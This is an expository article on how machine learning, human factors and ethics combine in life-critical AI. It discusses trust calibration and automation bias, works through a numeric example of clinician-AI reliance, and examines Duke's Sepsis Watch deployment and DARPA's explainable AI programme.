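# How machine learning, human factors and ethics work together on life-critical AI

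## What human factors, machine learning and ethics each bring to life-critical AI

Life-critical AI is artificial intelligence that can cause death or serious injury if it makes errors or if its users make errors in relying on it. Examples include software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, programs that read mammograms, tools that advise air traffic controllers, and systems that steer automated cars. Much of it is decision support, meaning it informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. A nurse who receives a sepsis warning still has to decide whether to act on it, so the patient's safety depends on both the warning and the nurse's decision.

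Specialists in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples, ask how accurate a life-critical AI model is. Human factors (or ergonomics) specialists study how people perform in technical systems and design those systems to fit them, so they ask how well the person and the model perform together. Ethicists ask who should bear which duties, such as checking the output, informing the patient and answering for any harm. Specialists in human factors and ethics tend to look at the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, procedures and institutions through which it works.

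A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A model can outscore doctors in a laboratory but make a ward no safer because the staff ignore it. A doctor and a model can do well together on average while the rules hold the doctor responsible for faults nobody could have seen. Research has not covered the three questions evenly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies, of which 86 compared people working alone with people working with AI. Accountability came up in 27 studies and patient safety in 31, but researchers mostly discussed these topics and seldom tested them. Some 121 studies reported positive results. The reviewers decline to treat that figure as an estimate of clinical benefit because most outcomes were short-term task scores and few concerned what happened to patients.

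### Dividing the work

Before machine learning reached hospitals, human-factors researchers had spent decades studying how people and machines work together. Their oldest topic is function allocation, which means deciding which tasks go to the person, which go to the machine, and when a task passes from one to the other. The classic text is a report on air traffic control by Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which set out what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Engineers call this comparison the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts. Read literally, the list recommends automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people, but the report also conceded that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and recognised that cost, training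 and the upkeep of skills might also affect the choice.

Maintaining operators' skills proved to be a large part of the problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and flight decks from the operator's point of view. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary set of tasks, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

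Monitoring an automated process and taking over from the automation are both harder than they look. Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process. People lose both without practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching may now be a beginner. Operators are also usually called to take over when something has already gone wrong, and they need more skill than usual. An operator summoned by an alarm has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing, whereas operators of manual plants would arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour early to do this. Monitoring is difficult because even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, as laboratory studies of vigilance have shown. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers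 without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge argued that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, a human supervisor who must decide whether to accept the computer's decisions has an impossible task. The argument is strongest when the machine is better at everything. If the person is still better at some cases, supervision can help, provided the person can tell which cases those are. She also mentioned an experiment in which performance got worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Forty years later, the loss of skill remains an open question in medicine. Strong and colleagues found that few of their studies raised it and none had followed it systematically over time.

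In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance. One form of misuse is automation bias, the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to accept an automated suggestion or miss a problem the system did not flag. In one example of misuse, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. The usual example of disuse is a paper mill whose operators rejected the automatic controllers.

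Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which they traced to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a warning system catches 90% of the patients who have a condition and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If one patient in a hundred has the condition, then among 10,000 patients the system raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. A nurse who starts to ignore them is responding to experience, and telling her to trust the system won't reduce the share that are false.

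*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital might let software collect vital signs and compute a risk score without human help, but only suggest a treatment, and leave ordering drugs to the doctor. The designer judges a proposed mix first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills, and then by factors such as the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The model has been widely influential, but Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that models of this kind may fail to describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, where outcomes likely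 depend on more than how a person processes information.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Misuse and disuse are both failures of reliance, which is whether a person follows, checks or overrides the system's output. Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

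The distinction matters because the two can change independently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts a 1994 experiment in which information about how an expert system worked helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Lee and See describe a more surprising result, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%) when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Researchers still often conflate the two concepts, and Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust.

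Lee and See divide appropriate trust into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if a user feels "fairly confident" throughout when the model is nearly perfect on some inputs and little better than chance on others. Specificity is how narrowly trust attaches to a part of the system or a moment in time. A pilot might trust an autopilot in cruise but not in one descent mode, or trust it less as the weather changes. Life-critical work needs a strict standard, so trust calibration here means the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do in the case at hand.

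Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires that ask people to rate statements about how dependable a system seems or how willing they would be to use it. They measure reliance by recording decisions. The overall rate at which people follow advice is not very informative, since someone who accepts nine suggestions in ten may be judging each one carefully or barely paying attention. It is more informative to measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. Experimenters need to know the right answers to compute these two rates, and need to include enough incorrect advice to make the second rate meaningful. It also helps to record each person's judgement before showing the advice, because a doctor who would have reached the same answer anyway has agreed with the machine without relying on it.

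Such measurements are scarce in medicine. Of the 57 studies in the Strong review that measured trust, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and only 6 measured calibration (some used several methods). The reviewers conclude that this literature cannot show how far stated trust and actual reliance diverge, or in which direction, and they recommend that future studies collect all three types of measure together.

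### Why overall accuracy is not enough

An invented example shows why these distinctions matter. A clinician faces 1,000 cases, of which 800 are common and 200 unusual. Working alone, the clinician is right in 80% of each kind. An AI is right in 97.5% of the common cases (780) and 60% of the unusual ones (120), so its overall accuracy is 90%. The pair's accuracy depends on when the clinician follows the AI's advice.

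| How the clinician decides | Right in 800 common cases | Right in 200 unusual cases | Right in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Always follows the AI | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Follows the AI only in common cases | 780 | 160 | 940 |
| Follows the AI only in unusual cases | 640 | 120 | 760 |

If a clinician is right 80% of the time and knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time, the only sensible policy is to always follow the AI. Over 1,000 decisions, that gives 900 correct ones when 940 are possible. To reach 940, the clinician needs to know where the errors lie, which the overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

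Counting how often the clinician follows the advice does not help either. The clinician who makes 940 correct decisions follows it in 800 of 1,000 cases. Another who follows it in 800 cases picked at random would average about 880 correct decisions. The two might give identical answers on a questionnaire, but they differ when correct and incorrect suggestions are counted separately. The selective clinician follows 780 of the 900 correct suggestions (87%) and 20 of the 100 incorrect ones (20%), while the other follows 80% of each.

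The totals in the table also hide an ethical problem. Moving from the clinician alone to always following the AI raises the number of correct decisions from 800 to 900, but lowers it from 160 to 120 among the 200 unusual patients. A hospital that adopted this policy would improve care for most patients and worsen it for a minority, and few people would call that a technical detail if the unusual cases came mostly from one ethnic group or age group. Machine learning practitioners can report accuracy separately for usual and unusual patients if someone asks, but deciding whether the trade-off is acceptable also requires an ethical judgement.

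Even tools built to calibrate users' trust in AI can rely on general benchmark scores. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness and intervenes when the gap grows too wide. The trial was small, with fifteen sessions on hiring, finance and law, but it exposed a flaw that the researchers reported. Their estimate of the system's trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score rather than from evidence about the user's task.

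### What learning from data changes

In practice nobody sorts cases into common and unusual for the clinician, as the example does, and learned systems make this old problem harder. Engineers who design a conventional autopilot choose its rules and can write down the conditions it handles, so a training course can teach pilots its limits. Developers of a learned model choose the data and the measure of success, and the fitting procedure produces the rule. The limits of that rule depend on what the training data happened to contain, and no specification lists them.

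*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes the difficulty in terms of an error boundary, the line between inputs that a model classifies correctly and inputs that it gets wrong. A user who learns where the line runs can rely on the model on one side and take care on the other. But people can't easily picture this line for images or other data with thousands of dimensions. In the paper's military example, a model learns to distinguish types of enemy vehicle by their camouflage, so it fails when the enemy paints a different vehicle in the same pattern. If the enemy then introduces a new pattern, the image falls outside the training data and the model's output means very little. A similar problem arises in medicine when a model is used at a new hospital with different patients.

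An AI's overall accuracy can also fall when it moves to a different hospital, even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the AI from the example is used in a specialist hospital where half the cases are unusual. Its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same, but its overall accuracy falls to just under 79%, below that of the clinician alone.

Tomsett and colleagues want people to adjust their trust case by case. To make this possible, they propose that models explain each output and give an estimate of uncertainty that separates cases where the evidence is ambiguous from cases unlike anything in the training data. If the clinician in the example could recognise each of the AI's 100 errors, and was right in 80% of those cases, as in the rest, the total of correct decisions would rise to 980. But this is a proposal illustrated with a made-up scenario, and it takes experiments, such as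 those of the DARPA explainable AI programme, to show whether explanations improve how people rely on AI.

Updates add a further difficulty, because retraining a model may shift its errors as well as reduce them. Suppose that a new version of the AI is right in 93% of common cases and 90% of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy has risen from 90% to 92.4%, so by the usual standards of machine learning it is the better model. But a clinician who still follows it only in common cases now gets 904 of 1,000 decisions right (744 common and 160 unusual), down from 940 with the old version. Following the new version in every case raises the total only to 924. The old version was less accurate overall, but the clinician could make up for its errors because they were mostly in unusual cases. A developer who tests the model alone would see only the higher accuracy and would release the new version.

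### Duties and the power to fulfil them

Someone has to answer for the decisions that go wrong under any of these policies. Accountability is the obligation to explain and answer for an outcome, with possible consequences. It is one of four senses of responsibility that researchers at York distinguish. In medicine, accountability falls to the clinician by default. Thirteen of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed held that the clinician remains responsible, whatever the AI contributed. Two pointed to a tension in this, because vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision while the clinician still has to answer for it.

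There is a reasonable case for holding the clinician responsible by default. The clinician sees the patient, can refuse the advice, and has a licence to lose, and a rule that names one person is easier to apply than one that divides blame among five organisations. But the default assumes that the clinician could have caught the error. That depends on how much time there was, how many false alarms had come before, and whether anyone had told the clinician where the model was weak, which are facts that human-factors research can supply. If supervising the machine is the impossible task Bainbridge described, a duty to supervise it settles in advance whom to blame but cannot protect the patient.

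"Moral crumple zone" is Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The legal counterpart in medicine is a "liability sink", a clinician who bears the liability for harm that an AI system's makers and buyers also contributed to. Meaningful human control is a standard meant to prevent both. It requires that an automated system respond to relevant human reasons, and that its behaviour be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Ethicists can state that requirement, but it takes a human-factors study to find out whether a particular nurse or driver understands the system, and engineers to make the system respond to the right reasons.

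## Sepsis Watch: building a hospital warning system with nurses and an anthropologist

Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can make the organs fail, and it is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, about one admitted patient in five developed it, and about one in ten of those patients died there. In October 2015 a group of the hospital's clinicians proposed a project to detect sepsis earlier, and work began the following April. The system, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department on 5 November 2018. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues describe it as the first full-scale deep learning technology (machine learning with layered neural networks) that a health system integrated into routine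 care.

### A disease without an agreed definition

Duke's staff had learned to dismiss an earlier warning system. For some high-risk patients, its message popped up in the electronic health record more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the messages. HIMSS, a health-technology organisation, says only 6.8% of the patients the system flagged had sepsis. Parasuraman and Riley traced this kind of disuse to false alarms.

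The clinicians also doubted that detection was the main problem. US hospitals have to report how often they complete a standard bundle of sepsis treatments and tests, including antibiotics, blood cultures and a blood test for lactate, within three and six hours. Duke's record was poor. Clinical leaders found that staff often completed some of the items but not the later ones. One doctor urged the team to "think beyond detection", and most of the functions in Sepsis Watch ended up tracking treatment.

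The model had to learn from past cases labelled "sepsis" or "no sepsis", but doctors don't agree on the labels. Competing definitions pick out different patients, as Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about the diagnosis. The team settled on a rule that a computer could apply. A patient had sepsis if the record showed at least two signs of widespread inflammation (such as fever or a fast heart rate), an order for a blood culture, and at least one sign of organ failure. The rule was close to the one behind the government's treatment measure. It also made a doctor's suspicion part of the definition, because no patient counted as septic until somebody had ordered a blood culture.

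*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which was developed on 42,979 admissions from October 2014 to December 2015, 8,160 of them involving sepsis. The data contained more than 32 million values across 86 variables, including age, past illnesses, vital signs, drugs and laboratory results. Each hour, a recurrent neural network, a type of deep learning model for sequences, estimates the patient's risk of meeting the definition of sepsis within four hours. The full design also has a statistical component that fills the gaps between irregular measurements. Duke left it out of the first live version to save engineering effort, which reduced accuracy only slightly.

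The researchers compared the models by counting how many cases each would catch early at three alarms an hour. Out of about 18 cases a day, the deep learning model caught 10.5, while the best of three scoring systems in common clinical use caught 5.8. Simpler machine learning methods came closer. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, caught 10.1, and Cox regression, a much older statistical method, caught 9.5. The deep learning model detected sepsis a median of five hours ahead. Three alarms an hour is 72 a day, so only about 15% of the model's alarms were right.

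Nurses, doctors from several specialties, statisticians, data engineers, software architects and interface designers all worked on the project. Neither of the team's two accounts lists a human-factors specialist, but two groups of social researchers did some of the work such a specialist would have done. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, conducted 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation to study how the system affected working relationships. Her funding came from outside Duke. A second study, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020), drew on interviews with eight nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019.

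Neither study was wholly independent. Elish co-wrote both of the team's accounts, four of Sandhu's fifteen interviewees had helped to design the system, and several of his co-authors were named as inventors of the model. If these ties biased the findings, they presumably did so in the system's favour, so the complaints the studies recorded are probably the more reliable part.

### From the health record to the bedside

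After a patient arrives in the emergency department, software copies new entries from their health record every five minutes and checks them against the definition of sepsis. The model updates the patient's risk score every hour. A tablet application shows each patient as a coloured card. Black means that the patient already meets the definition of sepsis, while red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk.

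The nurse who holds the tablet watches the emergency department from elsewhere in the hospital, alongside her other duties. She belongs to the rapid response team, whose nurses have critical-care experience and go to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. She hands over the tablet at the end of a twelve-hour shift. When a card turns red or black, she phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. The doctor doesn't see the application and hears about the alert only from her.

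If the doctor then rules out sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients, or to a monitoring list if the doctor is unsure. If the doctor decides to treat, three-hour and six-hour timers start, according to Duke Health, and the nurse uses the application to check that the patient gets each item in the bundle. If the patient is still waiting for an ordered antibiotic, she calls the bedside nurse. She also writes a note in the health record so that the doctors who admit the patient to a ward know what remains to be done.

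Like many decision-support tools, Sepsis Watch gathers and analyzes information automatically and leaves the decision and the treatment to people. Unusually, the Duke team placed a nurse between the software and the physicians, because a pop-up is easy to cancel. Physicians told Sandhu that they were more likely to ignore automated alerts, but that a call from a person got their attention immediately.

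The nurse's capacity also limited the number of alerts. Clinical leaders agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and they reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check where to set the threshold. On an average day, about 7 patients were at high risk and about 14 already met the definition of sepsis. A card turned red when the score passed 60%, but only 20% of the warnings at that threshold were correct. Anyone who read a score of 60% as a 60% chance of sepsis would therefore have greatly overestimated the risk. The designers had replaced the number with colours to reduce mental effort, which probably also made this mistake less likely.

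### Trust without explanations

Duke's clinical leaders preferred whatever model predicted best and gave explanations a low priority, despite a common view in medical AI that doctors can trust a model only if it explains its outputs. They reasoned that doctors treat sepsis in much the same way whatever its cause, so the reason for a high score would rarely change the treatment. It was also hard to define a correct explanation for a disease that nobody fully understands. And doctors already act on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, because regulators ensure the tests are reliable.

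No regulator vouched for Sepsis Watch in this way, so the hospital had to provide that assurance itself. Before launch, the team ran the model on live data for three months without using it on the wards, while clinical experts checked its output. They wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for staff, in the style of a drug label. The sheet lists the model's accuracy and intended use, and includes a warning against using it in intensive care, a note that the model doesn't give reasons for its scores, and an instruction to stop using it if its performance deteriorates. The team also registered the evaluation in advance, appointed an outside board to monitor safety, and openly discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met monthly to hear complaints and approve changes.

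Later evidence supports the emphasis on local testing. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluates a model installed in hundreds of US hospitals and made by Epic, a large vendor of health records software. The researchers studied 227,091 inpatient stays in four health systems and found that the model produced many false alerts and that its performance varied widely between institutions. They advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

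A nurse can learn from local validation how often the model is right at her hospital, but not whether a particular red card is right, which she needs to know to decide how much to trust it. The comparison with laboratory tests doesn't fully answer this objection, because a doctor who doubts a blood result can repeat the test, while running the model again on the same record would produce the same score.

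The team's answer, in effect, was that staff should check the patient rather than the score. The nurse reads the chart, the doctor examines the patient, and either may conclude that the model is wrong. This works well when the patient has visible symptoms. But the system is meant to warn staff before symptoms are obvious, when neither the chart nor the examination can confirm the warning. One nurse told Sandhu that doctors declined to treat patients whose vital signs looked stable, although the aim was to treat them before they became unstable. Doctors asked nurses why a patient was red, and the nurses had no answer. Some nurses did not feel confident enough to call until more results appeared in the record, and this delay used up some of the time that the early warning was meant to provide.

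Without explanations, users had to work out for themselves how the model behaved. One physician complained of getting a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour after every order for blood cultures. This fits the system's design, since a blood-culture order is part of the definition of sepsis, the inputs include tests and drugs that doctors order when they already suspect infection, and the score updates hourly. Doctors therefore got some calls about sepsis they had already considered. Showing users the main inputs behind each score might have revealed this on the first day.

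In the developers' own comparison, the black box caught about one more case a day than Cox regression, whose weights a person can at least inspect. The objection would be easier to dismiss if the black box had been far more accurate than the alternatives. One more patient a day is a lot when the disease is this deadly, but staff could question a Cox regression score. A hospital could reasonably choose either model, and it isn't obvious that it should always choose the more accurate one. Much depends on whether explanations really help people tell good advice from bad, which the DARPA explainable AI programme set out to test.

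The team also protected trust by presenting Sepsis Watch as a tool to support doctors and nurses, and by never using the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. This may have reduced resistance to the project, but it can't have helped people understand what they were using. Months after the launch, nurses and physicians told Sandhu that they didn't know enough to judge whether the model was valid, and some physicians didn't realize that it made predictions.

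Nurses trusted the system more than physicians did. The nurses used it every day and had seen it flag patients who later arrived in their own unit, while physicians remembered the cases it missed and the false alarms caused by lung disease. Even physicians who distrusted an alert said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Sendak and colleagues believe that staff trusted the model too much at first and adjusted over time, a change that interviews and observation can suggest but not measure.

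### Repair work

Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins wrote up the anthropological research in a report called *Repairing Innovation*. They argue that a new technology breaks existing ways of working, and that people must do "repair work" to mend them before the technology is useful. According to Data & Society's summary of the report, rapid response nurses did most of this work at Duke, and much of it was hidden and undervalued. Elish and Watkins consider repair work as much a part of innovation as building the model, and according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they think technological innovation always requires it.

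Sepsis Watch mainly disrupted the usual relationship between doctors and nurses. The rapid response nurses had previously had little contact with emergency physicians. Now a nurse who had not seen the patient, and whom the doctor might never have met, phoned to ask whether the doctor had considered sepsis. PS News (2023) describes this challenge to medical hierarchy as one of the major issues in the two-year study.

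Some doctors found the calls a nuisance. One told Sandhu that every call disrupted the department's work, and that calls with no new information were even less helpful. Nurses sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency. In the early weeks, some doctors also asked whether the calls had to do with lawsuits, because they worried about being sued for malpractice if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. Their fear resembles what Elish elsewhere calls the moral crumple zone, where operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, although these doctors kept real control over the decision.

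The nurses worked out how to make their calls acceptable to the doctors. They read the patient's chart first, which nobody had told them to do, so that they could answer questions and show that they had prepared. They grouped cases from the same part of the department into a single call, avoided shift changes, and began by asking whether it was a good time to talk. They were brief and polite. If a doctor disagreed, they didn't argue, and one nurse pointed out that the doctor had seen the patient, whereas she was looking at a screen. This avoided conflict, but it also meant that a nurse was unlikely to challenge a doctor who was wrong about a patient.

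The team changed the system as these problems came to light. At first the rapid response nurse passed treatment reminders through a charge nurse, who managed intake for the whole department. The team then had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. It also added the name of the doctor covering each patient to the health record. A new version of the application in January 2019 gave nurses more room for comments and showed which treatments a doctor had ordered as well as which were complete. After Sandhu's interviews, nurses no longer had to call about a patient if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment, which removed some of the most irritating calls.

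Most of these changes came from users' feedback or from Sandhu's study, so it is hard to say what the anthropologist's observations changed on their own. But one clear change came from the social scientists' early work, which showed that statistics impressed managers, while frontline staff cared more about individual patients. In response, the team developed reports on single cases for the doctors and nurses involved. Physicians had asked for something similar, because they wanted to know about the patients they had missed and the model had caught.

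Duke estimated that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who helped. It also created a full-time post to work with frontline staff. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the departments. A hospital that bought only the model would not get the benefit of this work.

### What happened to patients

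Duke presented its first results at a conference in 2019. According to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, the hospital completed the treatment bundle for an average of 28% of sepsis patients from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, and for 63% over the next two quarters. Bundle completion was the outcome the team had set out to improve, but this is a preliminary before-and-after comparison, and several things besides the model could have contributed to the increase.

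The hospital was under growing pressure to improve because the government was preparing to publish bundle scores. An average over nearly three years could also hide a rise that had begun before the launch. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. Sendak and colleagues report that from March to August 2018, before the launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. This measure is narrower than the one behind the 28%, so the two figures shouldn't be compared. At least one later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, cites some of these pre-launch percentages as if they showed an improvement.

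Even if Sepsis Watch caused the whole rise, the model may have had little to do with it. At about the same time, Duke introduced the prediction model, a trained nurse who chased up missing treatments, weekly performance reports and a campaign about sepsis. The clinicians had said from the start that most failures came from poor follow-up, and a nurse with a timer and a telephone might have fixed much of that without any prediction. A before-and-after design cannot separate the model's effect from that of the other changes. Duke would have had to compare the full system with the same nurses working from a simple rule.

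The team considered a randomised trial but decided against it, partly because clinicians may struggle to do the same task both with and without a computer's help, and partly because a small group of specially trained nurses would apply what they had learned to the comparison patients. Since this was a pilot in one working hospital, the team chose a before-and-after design and suggested a later trial that would randomly assign whole sites to the system.

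Duke has since claimed better survival too. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) credits Sepsis Watch with an 89% increase in bundle compliance since 2018 and a 27% reduction in observed-to-expected mortality, which compares actual deaths with the number a statistical model predicts for similar patients. A HIMSS page promoting its own scheme for rating hospitals' record systems reports a 31% fall in sepsis mortality. Neither organisation describes a study design alongside its figures. The 89% figure also doesn't match a rise in compliance from 28% to 63%, which is an increase of 125%. If a warning system prompts doctors to order more blood cultures, more patients with mild illness may meet the definition of sepsis, and the death rate among sepsis patients can then fall even if no more patients survive.

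Better-documented results come from other hospitals. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024) is another before-and-after study, of a different system in two emergency departments. Bundle compliance rose by 5 percentage points, and deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 points. The researchers believed they were the first to link the live use of a deep learning model to better outcomes for sepsis patients.

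The best-known mortality result belongs to the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) at Johns Hopkins. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that over two years the warnings allowed treatment to begin nearly two hours sooner. The 2022 study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. It didn't compare patients with and without the system, as the headline suggests. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to a quick response. Clinicians may respond fastest when the ward is quiet or the diagnosis is clear, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded. The result is good evidence that patients do better when someone acts promptly on an alert, but weaker evidence that installing the system saves lives.

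Johns Hopkins researchers also interviewed clinicians who used TREWS, and heard much the same as the Duke team. The clinicians saw themselves as working with the system rather than handing their judgement over to it. They came to trust it through experience and their colleagues' endorsement, without a deep understanding of machine learning.

Sepsis Watch, which is still in use, expanded to the emergency departments of Duke's two community hospitals in June 2019. A second version went live at one of them, Duke Regional, on 24 June 2024 and sent staff 614 pages about 436 patient visits in its first 60 days. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also tested the model on data from about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a separate community health system. Such a test can show whether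 the predictions are accurate for new patients, but whether treatment improves will also depend on who makes the telephone calls.

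## The DARPA explainable AI programme: testing whether explanations calibrate trust

The hospital that built Sepsis Watch gave its staff no reasons for individual scores. The opposite approach is to explain each output, in the hope that users who see why a model gave an answer can tell good answers from bad. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tested this idea on a large scale in its explainable AI (XAI) programme. The programme began in May 2017 and was planned to last four years (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*).

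DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who must decide which items flagged by an algorithm are worth reporting, when many are false alarms. The other was an operator who must decide which missions to hand to an autonomous vehicle. Both need to know when the system is likely to fail. But the most accurate techniques of the time, such as deep learning, tended to be the hardest to explain. DARPA wanted models that people could understand without a loss of accuracy.

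### Engineers, psychologists and an outside evaluator

Eleven teams, most led by universities, built the explainable systems. Some modified deep learning so that parts of a network corresponded to things a person could name, such as wheels and handlebars. Others used models with a more readable structure, or treated a finished model as a black box and varied its inputs to work out roughly what it was doing.

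A twelfth team supplied the psychology. Its members, who included Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, the company MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University. They worked in the tradition of naturalistic decision-making, which studies how experienced people make decisions in real work and overlaps heavily with human factors. DARPA had planned for this expertise from the start. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective applicants, listed a psychological model of explanation as one of the programme's two technical areas. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the psychologists also reviewed the existing research for the engineers.

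The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. With the psychologists' help, it wrote a template for experiments in which people did a task under four conditions: with the new system and its full explanations, with partial explanations, with the same system but no explanations, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first and third conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, because the model is the same in both. The fourth condition shows whether making a model explainable has reduced its accuracy.

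This amount of testing on people was unusual. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* cites an estimate that only about 5% of explainability studies include any human-centred evaluation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers that did test explanations on people and found that they drew on hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences.

### From a good explanation to a good decision

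The psychologists' main contribution was a model of how an explanation leads to a better decision. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a series of hypotheses. The hypotheses are that good explanations satisfy users and help them form an accurate mental model of how the system works, and that an accurate mental model leads to appropriate trust and reliance, and to better performance by the person and the system together. Each stage needs its own measure because any step can fail.

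Suppose, for example, that a program has learned to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays partly by recognising the tubes that doctors insert to treat them. It explains each answer by colouring the part of the image that most influenced that answer.

The first measure is the goodness of the explanation. Researchers who didn't build the system judge the explanation against a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. The coloured patch might well pass, since it is easy to see and lies over the correct lung.

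Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The psychologists wrote a short questionnaire to measure it, in which users rate whether, for example, an explanation has enough detail or lets them judge when to trust the system. They asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting, only three of whom described themselves as psychologists, whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. Eight students and junior researchers then used the questionnaire to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technologies such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were thin and contained irrelevant details as well as false statements. The test therefore doesn't show whether users would give low ratings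 to the dangerous kind of bad explanation, one that is detailed and fluent but wrong.

Later researchers have doubted that users' satisfaction with an explanation indicates much about its quality. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations will make users more satisfied, even if they are poor or incorrect. If so, a study that compares users' satisfaction with and without an explanation will almost certainly favour the explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) quotes a review which found that much of the literature relied on questionnaires and interviews about satisfaction, and warned that lay people's ratings may not reflect an explanation's quality.

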